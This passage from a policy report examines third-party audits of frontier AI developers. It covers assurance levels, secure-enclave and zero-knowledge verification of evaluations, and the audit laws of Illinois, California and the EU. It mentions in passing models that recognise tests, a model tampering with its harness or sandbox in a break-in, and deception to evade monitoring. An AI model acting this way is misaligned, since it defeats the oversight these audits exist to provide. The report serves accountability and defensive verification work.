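| METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report | AAL-1, according to Brundage and colleagues | Non-public documents, but heavy reliance on Anthropic's answers |
| METR's reviews of the case for Claude Opus 4.6 | AAL-1 | Close reading of the argument, with few records that METR could check itself |
| SecureBio's tests of Astra | Below AAL-1 | Four days on one kind of risk |
| UK AISI's tests of Astra | An evaluation using AAL-1 methods | Strong tests of the model, but no review of OpenAI's decisions |
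| METR's Frontier Risk Report | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 | Internal models at four companies, but much evidence from the companies themselves |
| The Hugging Face investigation | AAL-1, with parts of AAL-2 | Direct evidence about one incident, but only six days on site |
| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1 | Six weeks with selected models and contacts |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | Four months with training data and monitoring records, but OpenAI can withhold material |
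| METR at Anthropic | Close to AAL-2 | Wide access to internal systems as an embedded evaluator, but no completed audit yet |
| AVERI's pilot with Google | Not an audit | A trial of secure access, with no review of Google's practices |

None of these comes close to AAL-3 as a whole, because no outside evaluator is free to examine whichever decisions it chooses over several years. Several don't fit neatly into one level. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on the companies' most capable internal models, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but its assessment window was only a month. METR has wide access at Anthropic, but not to the models' architecture. A single grade hides this unevenness, so Brundage and colleagues offer a partial solution by asking auditors to publish the scope, the exclusions and any refusals of access along with the level.

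### Objections to audits

Too few people can do this work. Sending each of the six companies that signed the White House document a team the size of METR's at Anthropic would take 36 people, or most of METR's staff. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, training academics, and letting specialists in fields such as biology work under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. Many experts own shares in AI companies, so the proposal would bar anyone with shares in the audited company from leading the audit, but let them contribute after disclosing their shares. These are sensible ways to enlarge the pool, but training takes time. If a law requires more audits than competent people can carry out, companies will probably get cheap, careless ones, as the plants in Gujarat did. Brundage also worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits".

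Small auditors may also turn down the riskiest companies for fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow agreed practices. This protection would have to be narrow, or neither the auditor nor the developer might be liable for some harms.

Auditors also lack agreed standards. Brundage calls AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, an early "bronze standard" and wants a much more detailed one for audits. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* still lists standards for access and conflicts of interest among the sample projects for its research programme. For now, auditors would have to use each company's own policies, existing laws and industry best practice, so a company with a lenient policy would get an easy audit.

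Even so, an audit against a company's own policy would be worth having. An auditor could have asked OpenAI what its rule on long-range autonomy meant before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, when the answer could still have affected the release. Waiting for perfect standards would be unwise, since they take years to write and AI abilities can change within months. Companies may also learn to satisfy very detailed standards without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals fixed and let the tests change, under a body like the board that oversees American financial auditors.

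A more worrying objection is that people will take "audited" to mean "safe". Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the public expects them to rule out fraud and they promise much less. Stating the assurance level should help careful readers. Brundage and colleagues also want a certification to lapse when the system changes significantly. But they call AAL-1, which involves a few weeks of work, an audit, while acknowledging that some other fields would not. Companies will emphasize the word "audit" over the level when they advertise, so it would be safer to call AAL-1 a limited review.

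Giving auditors deep access could also leak secrets. Besides having auditors work on site, a company can limit the damage from a leak by dividing its most sensitive information among several of them. However, this makes it harder for any one auditor to understand the company as a whole. Enclaves like the one in AVERI's pilot can protect weights and test questions, though not what an engineer says in an interview. But an audit that found weak security could prevent more leaks than it caused. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

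Finally, audits may favour large companies, which can afford them more easily. Voluntary audits also put careful companies at a financial disadvantage, because careless ones can avoid the expense. The Illinois law, which AVERI endorsed, covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million audit would be a small burden for them, at less than 0.2% of revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a developer that does not prioritise selling to outside customers. A company like that could build a very capable model while earning almost nothing. It would be better to base the requirement on what a company's models can do, and to help small developers pay from a common fund.

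## Checking results with cryptography and secure hardware

An audit is of little use if the company later serves a different model from the one the auditor tested, and outsiders usually have to take the company's word that it has not. Cryptography can replace some of this trust with a calculation anyone can repeat. It can also let the developer keep its model secret and the evaluator keep its questions secret during the test.

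The test questions need protection because models often learn from leaked ones. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Google's pilot with AVERI, cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models.

### Fingerprints and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters whether the file holds one sentence or all of a model's weights. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

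A company that publishes a fingerprint commits itself to a file without showing it. If it releases the file later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the contents have not changed. Short or predictable files need extra protection, because an outsider could hash every likely version until one matched. The company therefore joins a long random string r to the file and publishes

commitment = hash(r, file)

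It keeps r secret until it releases the file.

A cryptographic commitment would have helped in the gpt-oss review, where OpenAI did not show METR its risk thresholds. OpenAI could have published a commitment to the thresholds before the tests, which would have kept them secret but let it prove later that it had not changed them. This would have worked only if OpenAI published a single commitment, since a company with several could later reveal whichever threshold suited the results.

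### A test with secrets on both sides

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the whole test inside a secure enclave. With commitments added at the start, the design works as follows.

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its model. The evaluator publishes the fingerprints of its questions and its scoring program.
2. A secure processor starts an enclave from software that both sides can inspect. The enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
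3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint of the enclave's software and the public key. This is hardware attestation, and both sides check it before sending anything.
4. The developer uploads its encrypted model, and the evaluator its encrypted questions and scoring program.
5. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their fingerprints, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
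6. The processor signs a second report, which ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the scoring program. The enclave publishes this report in a public log.
7. An outsider checks the signature and the enclave's software, then compares the other fingerprints with those from the first step.

The signature is hard to forge because each chip derives its signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Trask and colleagues describe two further precautions. The person checking the report first sends the chip a fresh random number to include in it, so that a company cannot pass off an old report as new. Outsiders should be able to rebuild the enclave's software from public source code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise they know only that the enclave ran some fixed program,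 not what the program does.

Developers may want to hide a model's weights and also the code that runs it. Trask and colleagues suggest letting them black out parts of the code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's code to allow this was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect.

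### What the trials cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They compressed its weights to four bits each to save memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches its run on an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave only about doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came mainly from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using a suitable GPU could cut the overhead to about five times, still far above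 Nvidia's figure of under 5%.

Compression lowered the model's accuracy on the general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. For developers who want to audit a compressed model and serve the full one, Schnabl and colleagues include an optional step in which an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the compressed version came from the full one. This proves the compressed model's origin, but not that the two models behave alike. Testing a weaker copy is a poor way to check a claim that the full model lacks a dangerous ability.

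Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running the test in the 2024 trial with Anthropic and UK AISI took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The transfer and computation took only 71 seconds of that. The trial used five rows of test data, so both would take much longer in a serious evaluation.

Donors have paid for much of this work. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year grant of $10.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

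### Testing model A and serving model B

Suppose a company has model A audited and then serves model B, which is cheaper to run and refuses fewer harmful requests. A's fingerprint begins with 7c1e and B's with 52fa. The public log shows that the model whose fingerprint begins with 7c1e passed the audit.

Users who receive only text cannot easily tell which model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several ways a provider could exploit this, such as serving a compressed model or sending a random share of requests to a different one.

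Schnabl and colleagues would expose the switch by serving the model from an enclave too. Before accepting prompts, the serving enclave fetches the audit record and computes the fingerprint of the weights the company has loaded. If it finds 52fa instead of 7c1e, it stops. If the fingerprints match, every reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. Users can compare the fingerprint in this statement with the one in the audit record.

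The company could avoid this by serving B from ordinary servers. Nobody would then see the fingerprint 52fa, so the only clue would be a missing signature. Somebody therefore has to monitor the whole serving system, either by checking that every server that answers users runs an attested enclave or by sampling replies. If an auditor samples 300 replies at random and all carry valid signatures for 7c1e, the formula for clean runs gives 95% confidence that at most about 1% of replies come from anything else. The auditor's accounts must look like everyone else's, or the company could send the auditor to A and other users to B.

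The attested fingerprint also has to cover the model's filters, standing instructions and settings. A model's weights are the same whether its filters are on or off, so a fingerprint of the weights alone would not have revealed that Anthropic's contractor chats ran without filters.

A mismatch means that the audit no longer covers the model in use. It does not prove that the company cheated, since even a harmless update changes the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues describe no public fingerprint of Gemini's weights in the Google pilot, so users of Flash-Lite could not make the comparison.

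Some methods look for a switch without an enclave. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests services that pass requests on to other companies' models. It compares their answers with a profile of how the claimed model behaves, and can estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. But the profile has to come from a source known to serve the real model, so the method is little help if the developer itself makes the switch.

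In *TOPLOC*, Ong et al. instead have the server record a summary of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. They report no false alarms and no missed cases in their tests. Checking the summary requires a copy of the model, so the method is more useful to an embedded evaluator than to the public.

### Flawed chips and trusted manufacturers

Attestation fails if someone can extract a chip's keys or interfere with an enclave while it runs. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system to withstand attackers who control the network or the machine, but they cite several successful attacks on enclaves. Some exploited patterns in the encrypted memory, and others used malicious interrupts or caused the processor to misidentify where its data was stored. A developer that hosts the test in its own data centre is well placed to try such attacks because it can open the machine.

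Outsiders can refuse reports from chips and software versions with known flaws, but only once someone has discovered the flaw. An evaluator would then have to repeat any important test that had relied on a vulnerable version.

Another option is to run the test on chips from two manufacturers. Suppose each type has a 5% chance of being secretly broken, and the two chances are independent. If outsiders accept a score only when both chips produce it, a company must break both to fake the result, and the chance that both are broken is 0.25%. But a thief who wants the model weights or the test questions needs only one broken chip, and the chance of that is nearly 10%. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that using two manufacturers makes the score more trustworthy but the secrets less safe.

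Trust in the manufacturers is harder to avoid. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break an enclave's guarantees, which they consider unlikely. This argument is strongest when the cloud company has no stake in the result. It is weaker for Google's pilot, where the developer owned the cloud, and for the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, where Amazon supplied both the cloud and the secure hardware. A test would be more convincing if it ran on a third party's cloud and the evaluator verified the attestation itself.

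Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could stop a model that tampers with its own harness or sandbox, because the fingerprint would no longer match. This would be valuable after the Hugging Face break-in. But in the process they describe, the processor fingerprints each piece of software as it loads. To catch later tampering, it would have to measure the software again during the test.

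### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. Outsiders have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not a chip maker.

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. To check a claim that X × Y = Z, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

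X × (Y × r) = Z × r

For n by n grids of numbers, this check takes roughly n² steps, whereas the standard way of multiplying X by Y takes n³. Proof systems work with remainders after division by a prime number p. If Z is wrong, it passes the check with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in a billion when p is near two billion. Many proof systems for AI models extend this idea to the whole computation. In a zero-knowledge system, the verifier runs these checks on committed values it cannot see.

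*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used short proofs of this kind to show that a model with private weights had reached a stated score on public inputs. The method keeps the developer's weights secret, but because the evaluator's test inputs are public, a model could still have learned the answers beforehand.

The proofs were also slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, taking 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with seven billion parameters. The paper proposes a much faster check that opens only the values along a path through the model, but this reveals the weights on that path.

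*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That is at least 41 times as long as running the model, but costs only 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds. The proof is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg intends the system for models whose weights are already public.

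Anthropic has built a system called FlashProve that does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. It proves passages of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. By default, though, each proof confirms only the token that follows the passage. Checking a whole reply requires an optional, looser test.

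Both systems require a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B produces the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A company would have to serve this version to its users for the proof to apply to the model they use.

Long agent tests would be even harder to verify. One attempt on UK AISI's cyber ranges has a budget of 100 million tokens. At Solberg's rate, proving that many would take 26 days on one GPU and cost about $1,560. The true cost would be higher, because proofs become more expensive as the context gets longer. A company could afford that for an important test. But the proof would cover only what the model wrote, so the evaluator would need separate evidence that the simulated network had responded correctly.

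### The test, the staff and hidden models

Suppose the public log records that model 7c1e gave harmful answers to 2% of the questions in test 90ab. If the cryptography and the hardware are sound, the model did get that score on that test. But the test may still be bad, and a model that can recognise tests may also do so inside an enclave. Keeping the questions secret makes their quality harder to judge, because outsiders see only the fingerprint 90ab. The evaluator could publish the questions once it stops using them, and anyone could then check that they match the fingerprint.

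A signed score is also not evidence that staff followed the company's rules. Even a perfect attestation of the ExploitGym scores would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alert.

The score also doesn't rule out a stronger model elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues hope that proofs of how a company used its computing power could show that it has no unaudited models, or limit how large such models could be. In one approach, the developer commits to checkpoints during training, and a verifier repeats randomly chosen stretches to see whether it gets nearly the same weights. The verified runs should then account for the time the company's chips were in use.

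Any unexplained time puts a limit on what the company could have trained in secret. Training takes roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

operations. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 chips, 1% of a month's computing power came to 720,000 chip-hours. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, that amounts to about 10^24 operations. This is enough to train a model with 50 billion parameters on about 3.5 trillion tokens. Such a model would be well behind the frontier but still capable, so an auditor might want the company to account for 99.9% of its chip time, which would cut the limit to a tenth.

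Signed reports from every chip would make the records harder to falsify, but they would not reveal chips that the company had rented without telling the auditor. Brundage and colleagues reserve these reports for AAL-4.

Proofs about a finished model do not close this gap. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves in zero knowledge that committed weights reach a stated level of accuracy in predicting text. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes or less, plus the time to commit to the weights. But the company may have other weights that it has never committed to.

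## Laws that require outside audits: Illinois, California and the European Union

Most outside checks on AI companies have depended on the companies' consent. Illinois will be the first American state to require one. In early July 2026 its governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, which requires the largest frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

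### Which companies need an audit in Illinois

SB 315's audit rule covers a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the revenue includes that of affiliated companies.

The company chooses and pays its own auditor. It cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The Illinois law does not include the reforms that made Gujarat's pollution audits more honest, such as random assignment of auditors and repeat checks. It also has no cooling-off rule, and a company can replace an auditor after an unfavourable report.

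The Act does not define "financial interest". The term would surely cover an auditor's shares in the developer. It cannot cover the audit fee, because the Act allows one, but whether it covers a consulting contract is less clear. A firm like Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic, would need to settle that question before becoming Anthropic's auditor.

### Does the auditor judge the framework itself?

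The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the internal use of its models.

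The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Suppose a developer sets its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model will reach it for years. The framework describes a threshold, as the Act requires, and the developer can comply with the framework by doing nothing. An auditor who considers the threshold reckless has no clear duty to report that.

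Two parts of the Act let a determined auditor investigate further. The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough power to carry it out. Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit of the whole section should cover such statements. If a company claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor may have to examine the evidence. But the prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it may not cover an honest mistake.

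The Act does not specify whose interpretation applies when a framework is ambiguous, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor has to decide only whether the company "substantially complied".

The required audit does not cover the rules on reporting incidents, which are in a different section. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

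### Access, publication and penalties

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published under the Act. The Act does not list interviews with staff or tests of the models, so a company could argue that documents are enough. The company may also make the auditor read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but the auditor would find it hard to compare a long policy with a year of records from memory.

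The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The company makes the redactions, and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by these offices from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to get some unredacted reports in other ways.

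A bad report carries no penalty itself, but it could give the attorney general strong evidence that a company had broken its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue, so bad publicity would probably hurt more. The Act does not let the state stop a release, and only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

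Timing is another weakness. A company could release a model and replace it before the next annual audit. The duty to have a framework also starts in January 2028, so an auditor early that year would have little conduct to check against the framework.

### California's auditor registry and verification organisations

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. The law allows developers to report that none did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Illinois's audit requirement with California's reliance on documents that developers write themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require audits either, but it creates a state office to oversee large developers.

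In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about auditors. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the AI audits that the law covers. They must show their registration number in advertisements and give each client a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

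AB 1405 prohibits auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client while they are working on its audit. An earlier draft would have extended the ban for 12 months after the audit. The final rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor could still hope for a job offer from the client soon after the audit ends.

Under the other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set up a way to designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants have to describe their qualifications and proposed tests. They may charge clients market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. Each organisation will report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but not on what it found at any company.

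SB 813 explicitly does not require a developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Its main incentive is that an audit that follows a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues the company over harm from its AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessment. That fairly describes the system for approving assessors, but companies don't have to use it.

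### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

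Under the Code, a developer must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model as well as testing it internally. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets certain conditions.
- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

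The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few capable evaluators. The developer also chooses the evaluator. But the Code prohibits developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's test questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train the next model on the test.

This duty requires an evaluation of the model, not an audit of the company. The developer itself assesses whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, then reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office also receives the evaluators' reports. The public receives summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

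Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, and if they are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require changes to the model, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, 100 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

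The Commission chooses the experts and the questions, which avoids the conflict of interest in the Illinois system. But it investigates case by case, so a developer may go years without such a check.

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The White House Accord is voluntary, so companies face no penalty under it for breaking their pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and auditors get only the access that companies grant.

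The proposed federal law is much stricter. In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Unlike the Illinois Act, it separates compliance with a framework from the framework's adequacy. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. Very large developers would also need an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess, on an ongoing basis, whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate.

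The department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass its compliance audit with an empty one. The auditor and the assessor would both have a right of access to records, staff and systems. The assessor would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to disclose any material limits on its access.

An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It would keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This would give assessors a strong reason to report problems, perhaps even trivial ones.

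The test of adequacy is less convincing. Safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of a pandemic, and a very useful model could pass and still be quite dangerous.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

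### The rules compared

| Rule | Who needs an outside check | Who picks the auditor | What the auditor may see | What the public gets | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The company | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the attorney general wins in court |
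| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | Information about auditors | No penalty for the company under these laws |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, with two exceptions | The company | The model, with adequate information and time | Summaries where needed to address systemic risk | The Commission may investigate |
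| EU AI Act | Developers that the Commission decides to investigate | The Commission | The model, possibly including source code | No fixed report | Required changes, withdrawal, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty |
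| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The company | Records, staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (proposed) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The company, from licensed organisations | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Not settled in the summary; the full report goes to the Commerce Department | Recommended fixes, or an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |

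### Should audits be compulsory?

An audit mandate applies equally to careful and careless companies, so a careless one can no longer save money by refusing an audit. A legal right of access also means an evaluator doesn't have to stay on friendly terms with a company to get access. This benefit is smaller in Illinois, where the company can hire a different auditor the next year.

The other main argument for a mandate is that it gives audit findings consequences. When METR found weak reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports, it could only publish its objections. An auditor's finding under SB 315 could lead to a lawsuit, and one under the FRONTIER Act could cost the company money every day until the problem is fixed.

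Critics worry that compulsory audits will become box-ticking. SB 315 makes this more likely because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. A company can fail its audit if it promises to test every model for 20 days, but probably not if it promises "appropriate testing". Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would help, as would assessing whether companies' promises are adequate.

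At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards, Citizen Portal reports. A supporter replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements. The Chamber has a point, since Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and no detailed ones exist for frontier AI. But auditors don't need a mature science to check whether a company ran the tests or turned on the safeguards it promised.

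Large companies may also shape the standards to suit themselves. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Leaving the engineers out would waste their knowledge, and the state agency makes the final decision, but the agency could still end up relying on the companies for most of its expertise.

### Support from OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the governor signed it. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the model shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard. It calls this approach "reverse federalism".

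Supporters of these laws see such endorsements as evidence that the rules are workable and won't drive developers away. A critic can reply that the companies are backing rules they already mostly follow, in the hope of avoiding stricter ones. Both readings fit SB 53, which required developers to publish the kind of framework that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. Support for an audit requirement is more meaningful, because an audit exposes a company to findings it does not control. Support for adequacy assessments and for auditors the companies don't choose would be more meaningful still.

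### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies also object to following different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

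For these developers, the conflict is small so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York, and that only Illinois requires the audit. SB 315 would also let a company meet its requirements, including the audit, by complying with a federal law that the state had recognised as equivalent. The conflict would grow if several states required different audits. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Utah's lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory and what to do about companies selecting and paying their own auditors.

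President Trump's administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override conflicting state ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of these federal measures has removed the Illinois audit requirement.

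Political pressure can stop a state AI bill even without a statute that blocks it. In February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that a state frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill later died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Trahan released a revised summary on 19 November but has not yet released the full text. According to this summary, more protective state laws would survive.

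It may be hard to decide which law is more protective. The Illinois law would cover a developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years, while the audit rule in the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would not. But the federal bill has higher penalties and includes a review of adequacy for the largest companies.

As of early December the bill had not passed. If Congress does not act before its current term ends in January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said he did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028.
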